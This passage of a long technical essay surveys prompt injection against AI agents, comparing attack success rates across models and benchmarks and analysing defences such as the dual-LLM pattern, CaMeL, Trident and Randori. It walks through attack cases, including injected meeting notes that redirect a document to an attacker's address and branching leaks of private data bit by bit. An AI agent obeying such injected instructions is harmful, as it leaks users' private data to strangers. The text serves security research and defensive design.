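The last column of the table gives a simple explanation that fits almost perfectly. Suppose that these attacks could never break 37% of the cases, and that each attempt on the others had a 7.5% chance of success. An attacker would then break nearly all the vulnerable cases within a hundred attempts. Alternatively, the attackers may have run out of ideas and made later attempts too similar to earlier ones. In that case, a more inventive attacker might break many of the remaining 37%.

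Either way, the average is not a reliable measure of a particular product's risk. Under the simple explanation, an attacker with a hundred attempts has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding against a vulnerable product, and its developer can't tell from the average that the product is vulnerable.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted injections much better in some settings than in others. VentureBeat reports that in a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1%.

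### Rates in late 2026

Newer models are much harder to hijack. VentureBeat found that, without safeguards, single attempts to hijack Anthropic's browser agents succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model's largest safety gains as an agent were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

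There are too few scenarios to support the headline. Even if they were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, the test would have a 5% chance of showing no successful attacks when 2.3% of scenarios were vulnerable. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random.

Opus 5 let some attacks through on a broader benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the AI safety and standards bodies of the British and American governments. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen control. Against Opus 5, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models scored almost perfectly, and the Opus 4.5 results probably come from the older one. Comparing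 Opus 4.5's 63.0% with Opus 5's 2.0% would therefore exaggerate the progress.

Anthropic released two further models in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust yet on the external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists injected instructions evidently won't always refuse a malicious user.

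OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because the company reports a robustness score, where higher is better. VentureBeat notes that for GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested only connectors to outside services, using attacks it already knew. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second score implies that nearly 3% of indirect attacks succeeded, and indirect attacks matter most for an agent reading a stranger's email.

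*FrontierBreach*, by the security firm PromptArmor, compares models from different companies. The firm planted attacks in realistic professional tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It based the attacks on ones it had discovered in real products, and the attackers' aims included stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor allowed five attempts per case and ran every model at medium reasoning effort. It tested only the models, so a product with further safeguards might do better.

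| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic and Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic and Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 5 | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 5 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | 5 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 5 | 2.4% |

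The margins of error are about 2 to 4 percentage points, so the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 may be due to chance. The two results for Opus 5 are more informative, because PromptArmor's attacks had five times the success rate of those in Anthropic's benchmark, with a third of the attempts. PromptArmor sells security, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but real attackers are also motivated to find them.

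FrontierBreach also confirms that much of the improvement is real. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 33.3%, more than four times that of GPT-6 Astra. But progress is uneven. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 50.0%, worse than Kimi K3's 31.4%.

### How low the rate would have to be

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The falling rates don't contradict this, because a low rate on a test is not a guarantee. Researchers whom Willison quoted in June 2026 expected defense to remain "whack-a-mole" unless models come to perceive genuine roles in the text they process. But people use plenty of software without a guarantee, so a developer may reasonably ask how low the rate needs to be.

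A restriction on an agent is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the usefulness it removes. If the lost usefulness is worth *C* a year, the agent faces *n* attempts a year, and each success does damage *D*, the restriction stops being worthwhile when the success rate falls below *C*/(*nD*).

If an agent faces 15 attempts a year, a restriction costs its user $500 in lost time, and a successful attack does $1,000 of damage, the break-even success rate is 3.3%. The best models are already below that on some tests. But Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach from prompt injection costs $5.89 million, which would lower the break-even rate to about one in 177,000. Most successful injections would surely do much less damage, but even if the average were a hundred times smaller, the break-even rate would be about one in 1,700. Opus 5's single-attempt rate on Anthropic's benchmark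 is higher than that, at about one in 500.

Very low attack success rates are also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 177,000 succeeds, a tester would need about 530,000 attempts without a success, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack they tried. A new technique could suddenly raise the rate for everyone who uses the same model.

Scale makes this worse for popular products. An attacker who emails a million users once each, with a 0.2% chance of success per email, can expect to hijack 2,000 assistants. These successes would probably not be independent, since the assistants share a model and many would respond to the email in the same way. The attacker might hijack almost none of them with one wording and a large share with another, though the expected number is the same.

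Resistance alone may already be enough for some uses. An agent that collects public information for a draft has no secrets to leak, and somebody will read the draft before relying on it. A coding agent that works on a disposable copy of open-source code is similar, provided that someone reviews the changes. Resistance is not enough for an assistant that can read confidential mail and send messages, or for one that can make payments. An attacker can choose the moment and keep trying, and the user may be unable to undo the damage. Such an assistant needs limits that still hold after the model has followed an injected instruction.

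## The dual-LLM pattern and other restricted agent designs

Willison proposed a way to build such limits in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023). He assumed that any language model reading untrusted content could "go rogue at any moment", so it must not be able to take any action that an attacker could abuse. If it also handles private data, it must not produce links or images that could leak the data. Under these rules, an email assistant could not use the same model to read and send mail, so Willison split the assistant in two.

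### Two models and a controller

The design became known as the *dual-LLM (large language model) pattern*. The *privileged model* receives the user's request and may call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted content but may not call tools. Ordinary software called the *controller* connects the two models, runs the tools and keeps untrusted text in variables. The privileged model can refer to these variables by name and tell the controller to pass one on, for example to the quarantined model or into the body of an email, but it cannot read their contents.

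Suppose that the user again asks for a summary of her three new messages, including the one with the stranger's order.

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for a tool call that fetches the messages and stores them as VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the messages and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 is ready.
4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to summarize VAR1.
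5. The controller inserts the text and runs the quarantined model, which reads the stranger's order. The model may well try to obey, but all it can do is write text. The controller stores that text as VAR2.
6. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

The model that chooses the next action has seen only the user's request and two variable names, so the stranger's instruction cannot make it search for files. This holds even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction, as long as the controller never passes untrusted text to the model that chooses actions.

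Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories, such as "urgent" and "not urgent", the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because a category name cannot contain an injected instruction.

The quarantined model is close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but the privileged model that directs it is still an agent.

### What an injection can still change

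The stranger can still corrupt the summary, including its account of the other two messages, because the quarantined model read all three together. Even if the controller blocks links and images, the stranger could also leak private data by having the model include it in the summary in scrambled form, with a note telling the user to paste it into a website to see a funny picture.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a more serious gap, which Willison described in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In one example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the task correctly and has the quarantined model extract the address from the notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined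 model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model can't detect the substitution, so it has the document sent to the attacker.

In this attack, the agent takes only the actions the user wanted, in the right order. The pattern protects the agent's control flow but not its *data flow*, meaning which values pass from one action into another. DeepMind's design, CaMeL, adds checks on where each value came from.

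Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model would waste all the effort.

### Six patterns

Two years later, researchers from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere grouped Willison's idea with similar designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). They start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output should not cause harm later either, for instance through a link that leaks data.

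They describe six patterns, which a developer can combine. Roughly in order from least to most autonomy, they are:

| Pattern | What the model may do | What the pattern forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Pick from a fixed list of actions | Seeing the results of those actions |
| Context-minimization | Turn a request into a query, then present the results | Seeing the original request while writing the answer |
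| Map-reduce | Read each document separately, then combine the findings | Letting one document affect how the model treats another |
| Plan-then-execute | Write a list of tool calls for each request | Changing the list after reading untrusted content |
| Dual LLM | Direct tools and a quarantined model by means of variables | Showing untrusted content to the model that calls tools |
| Code-then-execute | Write a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Changing the program after reading untrusted content |

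In an action-selector agent, the model only matches a request in plain English to an action on a fixed list. A shop's chatbot, for example, could fetch a link to a customer's last order or send them to the password settings. The model never receives the results of these actions, so text injected into the results can't affect it.

Context-minimization guards against malicious instructions in the user's own message. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its answer from the query's results.

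In the map-reduce pattern, named after a method of processing large data sets, the software gives each document to a separate copy of the model and restricts what that copy can return. When the task is to collect this month's invoices, each copy answers only whether its document is an invoice. A malicious document can still trick the model into counting it as an invoice, but a forged invoice could do the same without prompt injection.

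The same pattern helps the recruiter whose system scores CVs. If each copy of the model reduces one CV to a few fixed fields, such as years of experience, an instruction hidden in that CV can still inflate the candidate's score but can't lower the other candidates' scores.

Plan-then-execute gives the model more freedom because it writes a new plan for each request. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a given address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the address, but it can rewrite the body of the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) therefore recommends further safeguards, such as giving the agent only the tool that its current step needs, so it can't send email while using a calculator.

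Narrow tools can still do damage when an attacker influences what they act on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has limited itself to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In their email example, a user asks for a reply to an attacker's message, and the injected assistant hides private information in the reply as invisible characters, which even a user who checked the draft carefully could miss.

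Such cases violate a strict reading of the principle, because sending an email is a consequential action and the attacker has determined part of its content. The more permissive patterns guarantee which actions run, but not that every action is harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in several of their designs and advise developers not to rely on any single pattern.

### A coding agent that cannot read examples

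The hardest of the paper's ten case studies is a software-engineering agent that reads documentation online, installs third-party packages, and writes and publishes code changes. Almost everything it reads could come from a stranger. An injection might make it write insecure code, install a malicious package or publish the company's secrets.

Asking the user to approve sensitive actions would defeat much of the purpose of automating the work, and an attacker could get around the approval step. Instead of asking to install a malicious package, a hijacked agent could add a line of code that requires it. The user might then install the package themselves when the program fails to run.

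Another option is to restrict the agent to trusted sources when it performs sensitive actions. How well this works depends on how well the sources are chosen, and it makes the agent much less useful.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent uses the dual-LLM pattern. A quarantined model reads a package's documentation and converts it into a formal description of the package's functions, in a strict format that might limit names to 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this description. They consider an injection unlikely to survive the conversion if the format is strict enough.

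The coding agent can then call a function whose name and inputs it knows, but it can no longer read what the function is for or see an example of its use. A programmer under the same rule could not read tutorials, discussion forums or the comments in other people's code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say this makes the agent less useful but do not measure by how much.

### When the email contains the next step

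Some tasks require an agent to use untrusted content to decide what to do, not just as a source of information. *Trident* (2026), which presents a successor to the dual-LLM pattern, classifies requests by how much the content decides. In "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late", it decides nothing. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet limits the subject to catering, but the email determines the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" limits neither the subject nor the actions.

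No fixed plan can cover the last request. Suppose Jane's email might ask the user either to pay an invoice or to move a meeting. A planner that hasn't read the email must write the same plan for both cases, and a plan that only pays invoices fails if Jane wants to move the meeting. The planner could include a branch for each possibility, but it would have to foresee them all. The email would then determine which branch runs, so an attacker who controls the email could choose the branch. A plan with a branch for every possible instruction would be no safer than an undefended agent.

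Fixed plans can also fail when no one has injected instructions. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them, but the service has moved to a new web address. A useful agent would look up the new address in the documentation, while one with a fixed plan would keep trying the old one. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance because each test failure determines what the agent should look at next, and each repair changes the next failure.

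*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Three commercial models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks without a defense. With CaMeL, which fixes the whole program in advance, they completed none. With a simpler defense that chooses the necessary tools at the start and disables the rest, they completed between 2% and 8%. This defense often disabled a tool whose purpose became clear only later.

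CaMeL's score of zero is expected, since Li and colleagues designed every task to require replanning. They also told the agents never to ask for confirmation, so an agent could not succeed by checking with its user. CaMeL also did poorly on the other benchmark, from *Trident*. With no attack, it completed 7% of the 45 tasks using GPT-4.1 and 9% using Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 without a defense completed about 86% with no attack, but only 20% under attack.

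How much these figures matter to real users depends on how often people ask for such things, which neither benchmark measures. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data, so they expect fixed plans to make such an assistant only slightly less useful. AgentDojo can't show whether they are right. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks as needing a new plan along the way, while *Trident* cites a broader count of 20 tasks whose steps depend on data.

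### Letting a little information through

Trident is designed to preserve replanning by giving the planner a limited amount of information about the untrusted content. A third model writes the agent's permissions before anything untrusted arrives. The planner still has no direct access to the untrusted content, but it can send the quarantined model questions that have a fixed set of answers. Ordinary software counts how much information each answer could carry: one bit for a yes-or-no answer, or log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits for a choice among three known vendors. The software also counts the information in signals such as whether a tool call succeeded.

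If all the answers in a task carry at most *b* bits, an attacker who controls them all can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. With zero bits, the attacker cannot affect the plan, just as with a fixed plan. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of this limit.

In practice the limit is loose. A typical run on the benchmark used roughly 24 to 36 bits, and 24 bits allow about 17 million courses of action. Even a single bit can do harm if it decides between a safe action and a dangerous one. The limit never stopped an action in the main experiments, so the protection came from hiding the text, restricting permissions and asking the user.

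Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the benchmark's tasks, depending on the model. It asked for approval about once per task. If the user approved everything, 3% to 5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded against an ideal user who refused every request that displayed the attacker's action. These tests used older models because newer ones resist many of the attacks without any defense.

Trident did much worse where the email decided which actions to take, completing 22% to 41% of those tasks under attack. When the request was as open as "do what this email says" and the user approved everything, 14% to 28% of attacks succeeded. *Trident* explains that no policy can always tell the user's intent from the attacker's here, because the user has asked the agent to obey an email that contains the attacker's order.

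A designer can still give this decision back to the user. The quarantined model could list what the email asks for, and the user could choose which requests to carry out. For that one step, the assistant would work in Karnofsky's tool mode.

### Narrow agents and the products that resemble them

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees as long as agents and their defenses depend on the current kind of language model. They advise developers to build agents for specific applications instead.

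Xiang and colleagues, whose team includes Kai Greshake, accept that there may be no guarantee against prompt injection but draw a different conclusion. People employ human assistants even though some fall for phishing emails, so for general-purpose agents they aim to make attacks difficult while keeping the agent useful. They would let information flow from the model that reads to the model that plans, and have another model judge each proposed change of plan from a structured summary, without seeing the raw text. This is a sensible goal for an agent whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but less reassuring for one that can make payments.

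Narrow agents can be useful, and they are still agents. An assistant that sorts a folder or sends invoices to the accounting department finishes the job without a person approving each step, which Karnofsky's tool would not do. Many businesses seem content with them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 deployed systems it studied in detail followed workflows that people had laid out in advance. One always looks up insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. In a wider survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. The developers' main motives were reliability and control, so this is evidence that restricted agents are useful, but not that companies built them because of attacks.

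GitHub, which hosts software projects, restricted an agent for security reasons. Its Agentic Workflows can fix a project's documentation or write tests for it without supervision, and the agent may read bug reports that anyone could have written. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company assumes the agent will try to misuse its access. The agent therefore has no passwords or access keys. It can read the project but can only request changes to it, and these requests wait until the agent has finished. Ordinary software then discards any kind of change that the project's developers have not allowed, limits the number of changes, for example to three proposed code changes per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links.

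This differs from the dual-LLM pattern because the model that reads the bug report also decides what to request. GitHub limits the damage a hijacked model can do instead of keeping the attacker's text away from that decision. If a person reviews the proposed code, the agent only advises, like a tool. But according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, developers can let some requests take effect automatically, including ones that merge new code into the project.

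Google borrowed more directly from the dual-LLM pattern for its Chrome agent, but isolated the model that reviews actions instead of the one that plans them. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the planning model reads web pages and is therefore open to injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. Text on a web page can't reach the critic directly, but an attack may still succeed if the action it causes looks like part of the task.

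Claude Code uses part of this idea. Anthropic's *How we approach security* says the agent fetches web pages in a separate context window to keep malicious instructions out of the main one. Under Willison's rule, that would not be enough if the model that reads the page returned free text, because an injected page could make it write a new injection for the model that acts.

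## CaMeL: fixing the program before untrusted data is read

The dual-LLM pattern stops a stranger from adding actions to an agent's plan, but not from changing where the agent sends a document. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a design that addresses this gap. A *capability* is a tag on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may receive it. Ordinary software checks these tags before the agent sends an email, makes a payment or takes any other consequential action. Willison complained that most proposals for stopping prompt injection just added more AI, but he welcomed CaMeL as the first credible one that relied on established security engineering.

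### From a request to a program

CaMeL keeps the pattern's two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program to carry it out, in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. The program can call the agent's tools and the quarantined model. It calls the quarantined model like any other function, passing it some text, a question and the type of answer to return, such as an email address.

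An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, then runs the program step by step. The privileged model doesn't see the results, but if the program fails, the model receives a censored error message and tries again. Untrusted data can therefore fill in the program's variables but can't add code to it, much like a visitor's input in a parameterized query.

The interpreter also records which values came from which others. If an email address comes from an untrusted file, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too, however ordinary it looks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that a capability lists a value's sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a Python function that inspects the call, its arguments and their capabilities. The policy either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. After a refusal, the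 system can ask the user whether to go ahead anyway.

### A changed recipient

For the request to send Bob the document named in the meeting notes, the privileged model might write this program:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_file(name)
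send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

As before, the notes contain a stranger's hidden instruction to give a different address for Bob. The document's sharing settings let only the user and Bob open it, and the developer's policy allows attachments to be sent only to people allowed to open them.

The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as coming from a file that other people can edit. The quarantined model follows the stranger's instruction in the notes and returns the stranger's address. The interpreter accepts this value because it has the form of an email address, but tags it with its source. It then fetches the document and copies the two permitted readers from the sharing settings into the document's capability. At the last line, it runs the policy and blocks the email because the stranger's address is not on the list.

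If nobody had tampered with the notes, the same program would have found Bob's real address, and the email would have gone out without anyone having to approve it. The policy compares an address with a list rather than looking for suspicious wording, so the stranger can't get past it by writing a more persuasive injection.

Which emails CaMeL blocks depends on the policy. Willison's version of the example has a simpler one, which allows an email only if the recipient is trusted. If the developer takes that to exclude any address from an untrusted file, the interpreter will stop the legitimate email too, and the user will have to approve it. CaMeL controls where data can go but can't ensure that the data is correct, so neither policy would help if the injection changed the document's name instead. As long as Bob is allowed to read both documents, he would receive the wrong one.

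### Results on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without a defense. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

None of the kinds of attack that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. AgentDojo did count two successes, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document asked for, and the attacker had written the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the test wrongly counted the quotation as obedience.

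Developers can recover some of the expense by using a cheaper model for the quarantined role, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. This model can even run on the user's own device, so the company that provides the privileged model never sees the user's files or mail. The privileged model, however, has to be fairly capable. *CapLite* (2026) describes a Slack task on which CaMeL, with the very small Qwen3-1.7B, queried the model 30 times without running any tools. Another small model, Granite-4.2-8B, returned no code.

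The 77% figure shows little about the policies' downsides. Garby and colleagues measured these by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies on and off. They also ran the tasks with planted injections, although not all of these runs finished.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
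| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the last 1% or so of attacks, but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. There were so few tasks that the margins of error are around 25 percentage points. But both models lost a similar share, and in a separate test with the policies on, CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks. Many of the tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying an account whose number is in a file. A user could have approved these payments, but the tests didn't include one.

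In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, fixing the program was enough, because the attacker needed an action that the program would never contain. The remaining third depended more on data flow. The policies are still worth having, because AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed list that predates CaMeL, and an attacker who knew that they could change only values would concentrate on doing that. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody has yet subjected systems like CaMeL to the kind of systematic adaptive testing that broke most of the earlier filters and trained models.

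Two of the five successful attacks came from a flaw in the program. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a loop that could run any of the agent's tools, depending on what the file said. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it gave whoever wrote the file almost as much control as they would have over an undefended agent.

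### Leaks through branching

CaMeL is not designed to prevent corrupted answers. An email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and no policy stops the program from displaying it.

The tags can also be wrong. CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted, so if the user pastes a stranger's text into a request, that text gets the user's authority. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made CaMeL's interpreter treat the value as trusted. Tags can also be lost when one agent includes an untrusted value in plain-language instructions to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes that agents pass such values, with their capabilities attached, separately from the instructions.

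*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proves, for a simplified model of CaMeL, that even correct tags can miss a leak. It compares an agent with an imaginary *reference agent*, which runs the same program under the same checks but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent is *relatively secure* if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. That is, if an injection lets an attacker tell two possible values of the user's private data apart, the attacker must also be able to tell those values apart by sending some message to the reference agent.

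This definition permits disclosures that the user intended. Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar doesn't count against the assistant, because the attacker could have learned the same information by requesting a meeting. But an injected instruction to include a private reset code would count, because the reference agent would never send the code.

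Dongol first considers a program that reads the user's private notes and a stranger's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the stranger. An injection in the email can leak the notes by making the model quote them. Tags prevent this by marking the reply as private, since it might depend on the notes, so the software refuses to send it. This makes the agent relatively secure however the quarantined model behaves, but it also blocks honest replies. Software that refused every call would meet the same security standard, so the agent's usefulness has to be tested separately.

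In the next program, the quarantined model's answer decides which of two fixed messages to send:

```
notes  = read_notes()                     # private
email  = read_email()                     # public
answer = ask_quarantined(notes, email)    # private
if answer == 1:
    send_email(to=sender, body="1")
else:
    send_email(to=sender, body="0")
```

Both messages are constants that the privileged model wrote before reading anything, so they have no private tag and the software will send either one. Without an injection, the quarantined model would base its answer on the email alone, and the sender would learn nothing about the notes. But an injection can make the model answer 1 exactly when the notes say 1, and the sender then knows what the notes say. The tags miss this leak because they only follow data from one variable to the next, and the private data affects which message is sent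 without going into either message.

This program leaks one bit, which may be all an attacker needs, for example if the notes record whether the user will accept a low offer. If the attacker can repeat the attack, each email can leak a different bit, and 14 emails would be enough to find any four-digit code, since 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000.

Dongol modeled CaMeL's normal mode, but CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tags each value with the conditions that control it as well as the data it contains. Strict mode should prevent this leak, but presumably by blocking both messages, even when the email is harmless.

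Tracking conditions completely is hard. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL correctly refuses to send an email inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance, but that a slightly longer program gets around the check. The program first sets a variable marking the user as rich, and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter never runs the line that changes the variable, so it never tags the variable as secret. A later branch can then use the variable to decide whether to send an email. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades.

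CaMeL can also leak data because it retries after a failure. Whether a policy stops a program can depend on a secret, and each new attempt starts with clean tags. An attacker who can cause enough attempts can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated two such *side channels*, ways of inferring data from a system's behavior, and acknowledged that CaMeL remains vulnerable to them.

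These leaks are much less convenient for an attacker than EchoLeak, which sent out confidential text in a single answer. The attacker doesn't write the program, so they need the privileged model to have written a branch they can use. But a company that needs to protect a short and valuable secret can't rely on CaMeL's tags alone.

### Policies, approvals and exceptions

Somebody has to write and update the policies, which CaMeL's developers describe as a burden on users. Willison says anything that makes users think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". After two decades of involvement in application security, he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permissions system.

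Strict policies also produce more exceptions for the user to approve. Some are unavoidable because the task depends on untrusted content, as when a user wants any meeting requested by email added to a calendar. In these cases CaMeL asks the user, who may start agreeing to everything if asked too often. Even an expert, the security researcher Troy Hunt, fell for a phishing email in March 2025 while jet-lagged.

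The scope of the user's approval also matters. Dongol describes an agent that asks its user to approve each reply before sending it. If the approval lets the agent use the email tool once, an injected instruction can make the agent use it first to send private data to the attacker. The user's own reply then fails because the approval has already been used. If the approval covers only one exact message, the agent can send nothing else, and the user gets the reply they approved. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little about the private data.

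Garby and colleagues tried to reduce the number of questions by letting the privileged model grant exceptions in advance. Their agent, Randori, resembles CaMeL, but its program can include an *endorsement*, a statement that an untrusted value is acceptable for a particular purpose. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the privileged model can endorse the account number before anything has read the file. Randori also tests its program on invented data until the program works, so that repeated attempts can't leak real secrets.

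With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. When Garby and colleagues disallowed endorsements, this attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks. Randori doesn't need the user to approve each exception, but it relies on the privileged model not to grant too many.

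A policy can also block a call too late. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an assistant for security analysts that must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the program leaves out this step, CaMeL detects the error only when the program tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. *CaMeLoT* adds software that checks every path through the program before any of it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. Because the check uses only the program, the model can revise its plan without receiving any information from untrusted data. The check sometimes rejects a safe program because it includes paths that could never occur.

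### Every branch before the first screenshot

AgentDojo's tools are functions with clear meanings, such as sending an email. An agent that operates a computer through its screen clicks and types instead, and the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is at that position. Such agents normally look at the screen after every action to choose the next one, which CaMeL forbids. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed in January that an agent can often do without this. In their CaMeL-NOVA design, a privileged model without access to the screen writes a program with a branch for every situation it predicts.

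Suppose the task is to find this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The program first has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. A second quarantined model compares the description with a prediction, such as a browser being open on a weather site. The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch, which might open a browser, look for a search box or dismiss a cookie notice. When the program needs to click something, the vision model supplies the coordinates. The privileged model has to anticipate all these steps from a one-sentence request, without knowing whether a browser is open.

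The resulting programs are much larger than CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo. The table gives averages per program.

| | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, basic version | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA program are fallbacks that don't run in a given run of the program, but they help it complete many more tasks. Given three attempts per task, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35 of 60 tasks, while the basic version completed 11.

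Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves small open models by up to 19%. Both figures are maximums, so they overstate the design's typical performance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 tasks without a defense. CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28%) on a single attempt. Taking the best of five is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt will work, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have changed something. Claude's score without a defense was also lower than usual because Foerster and colleagues limited it to 15 steps to save time and money.

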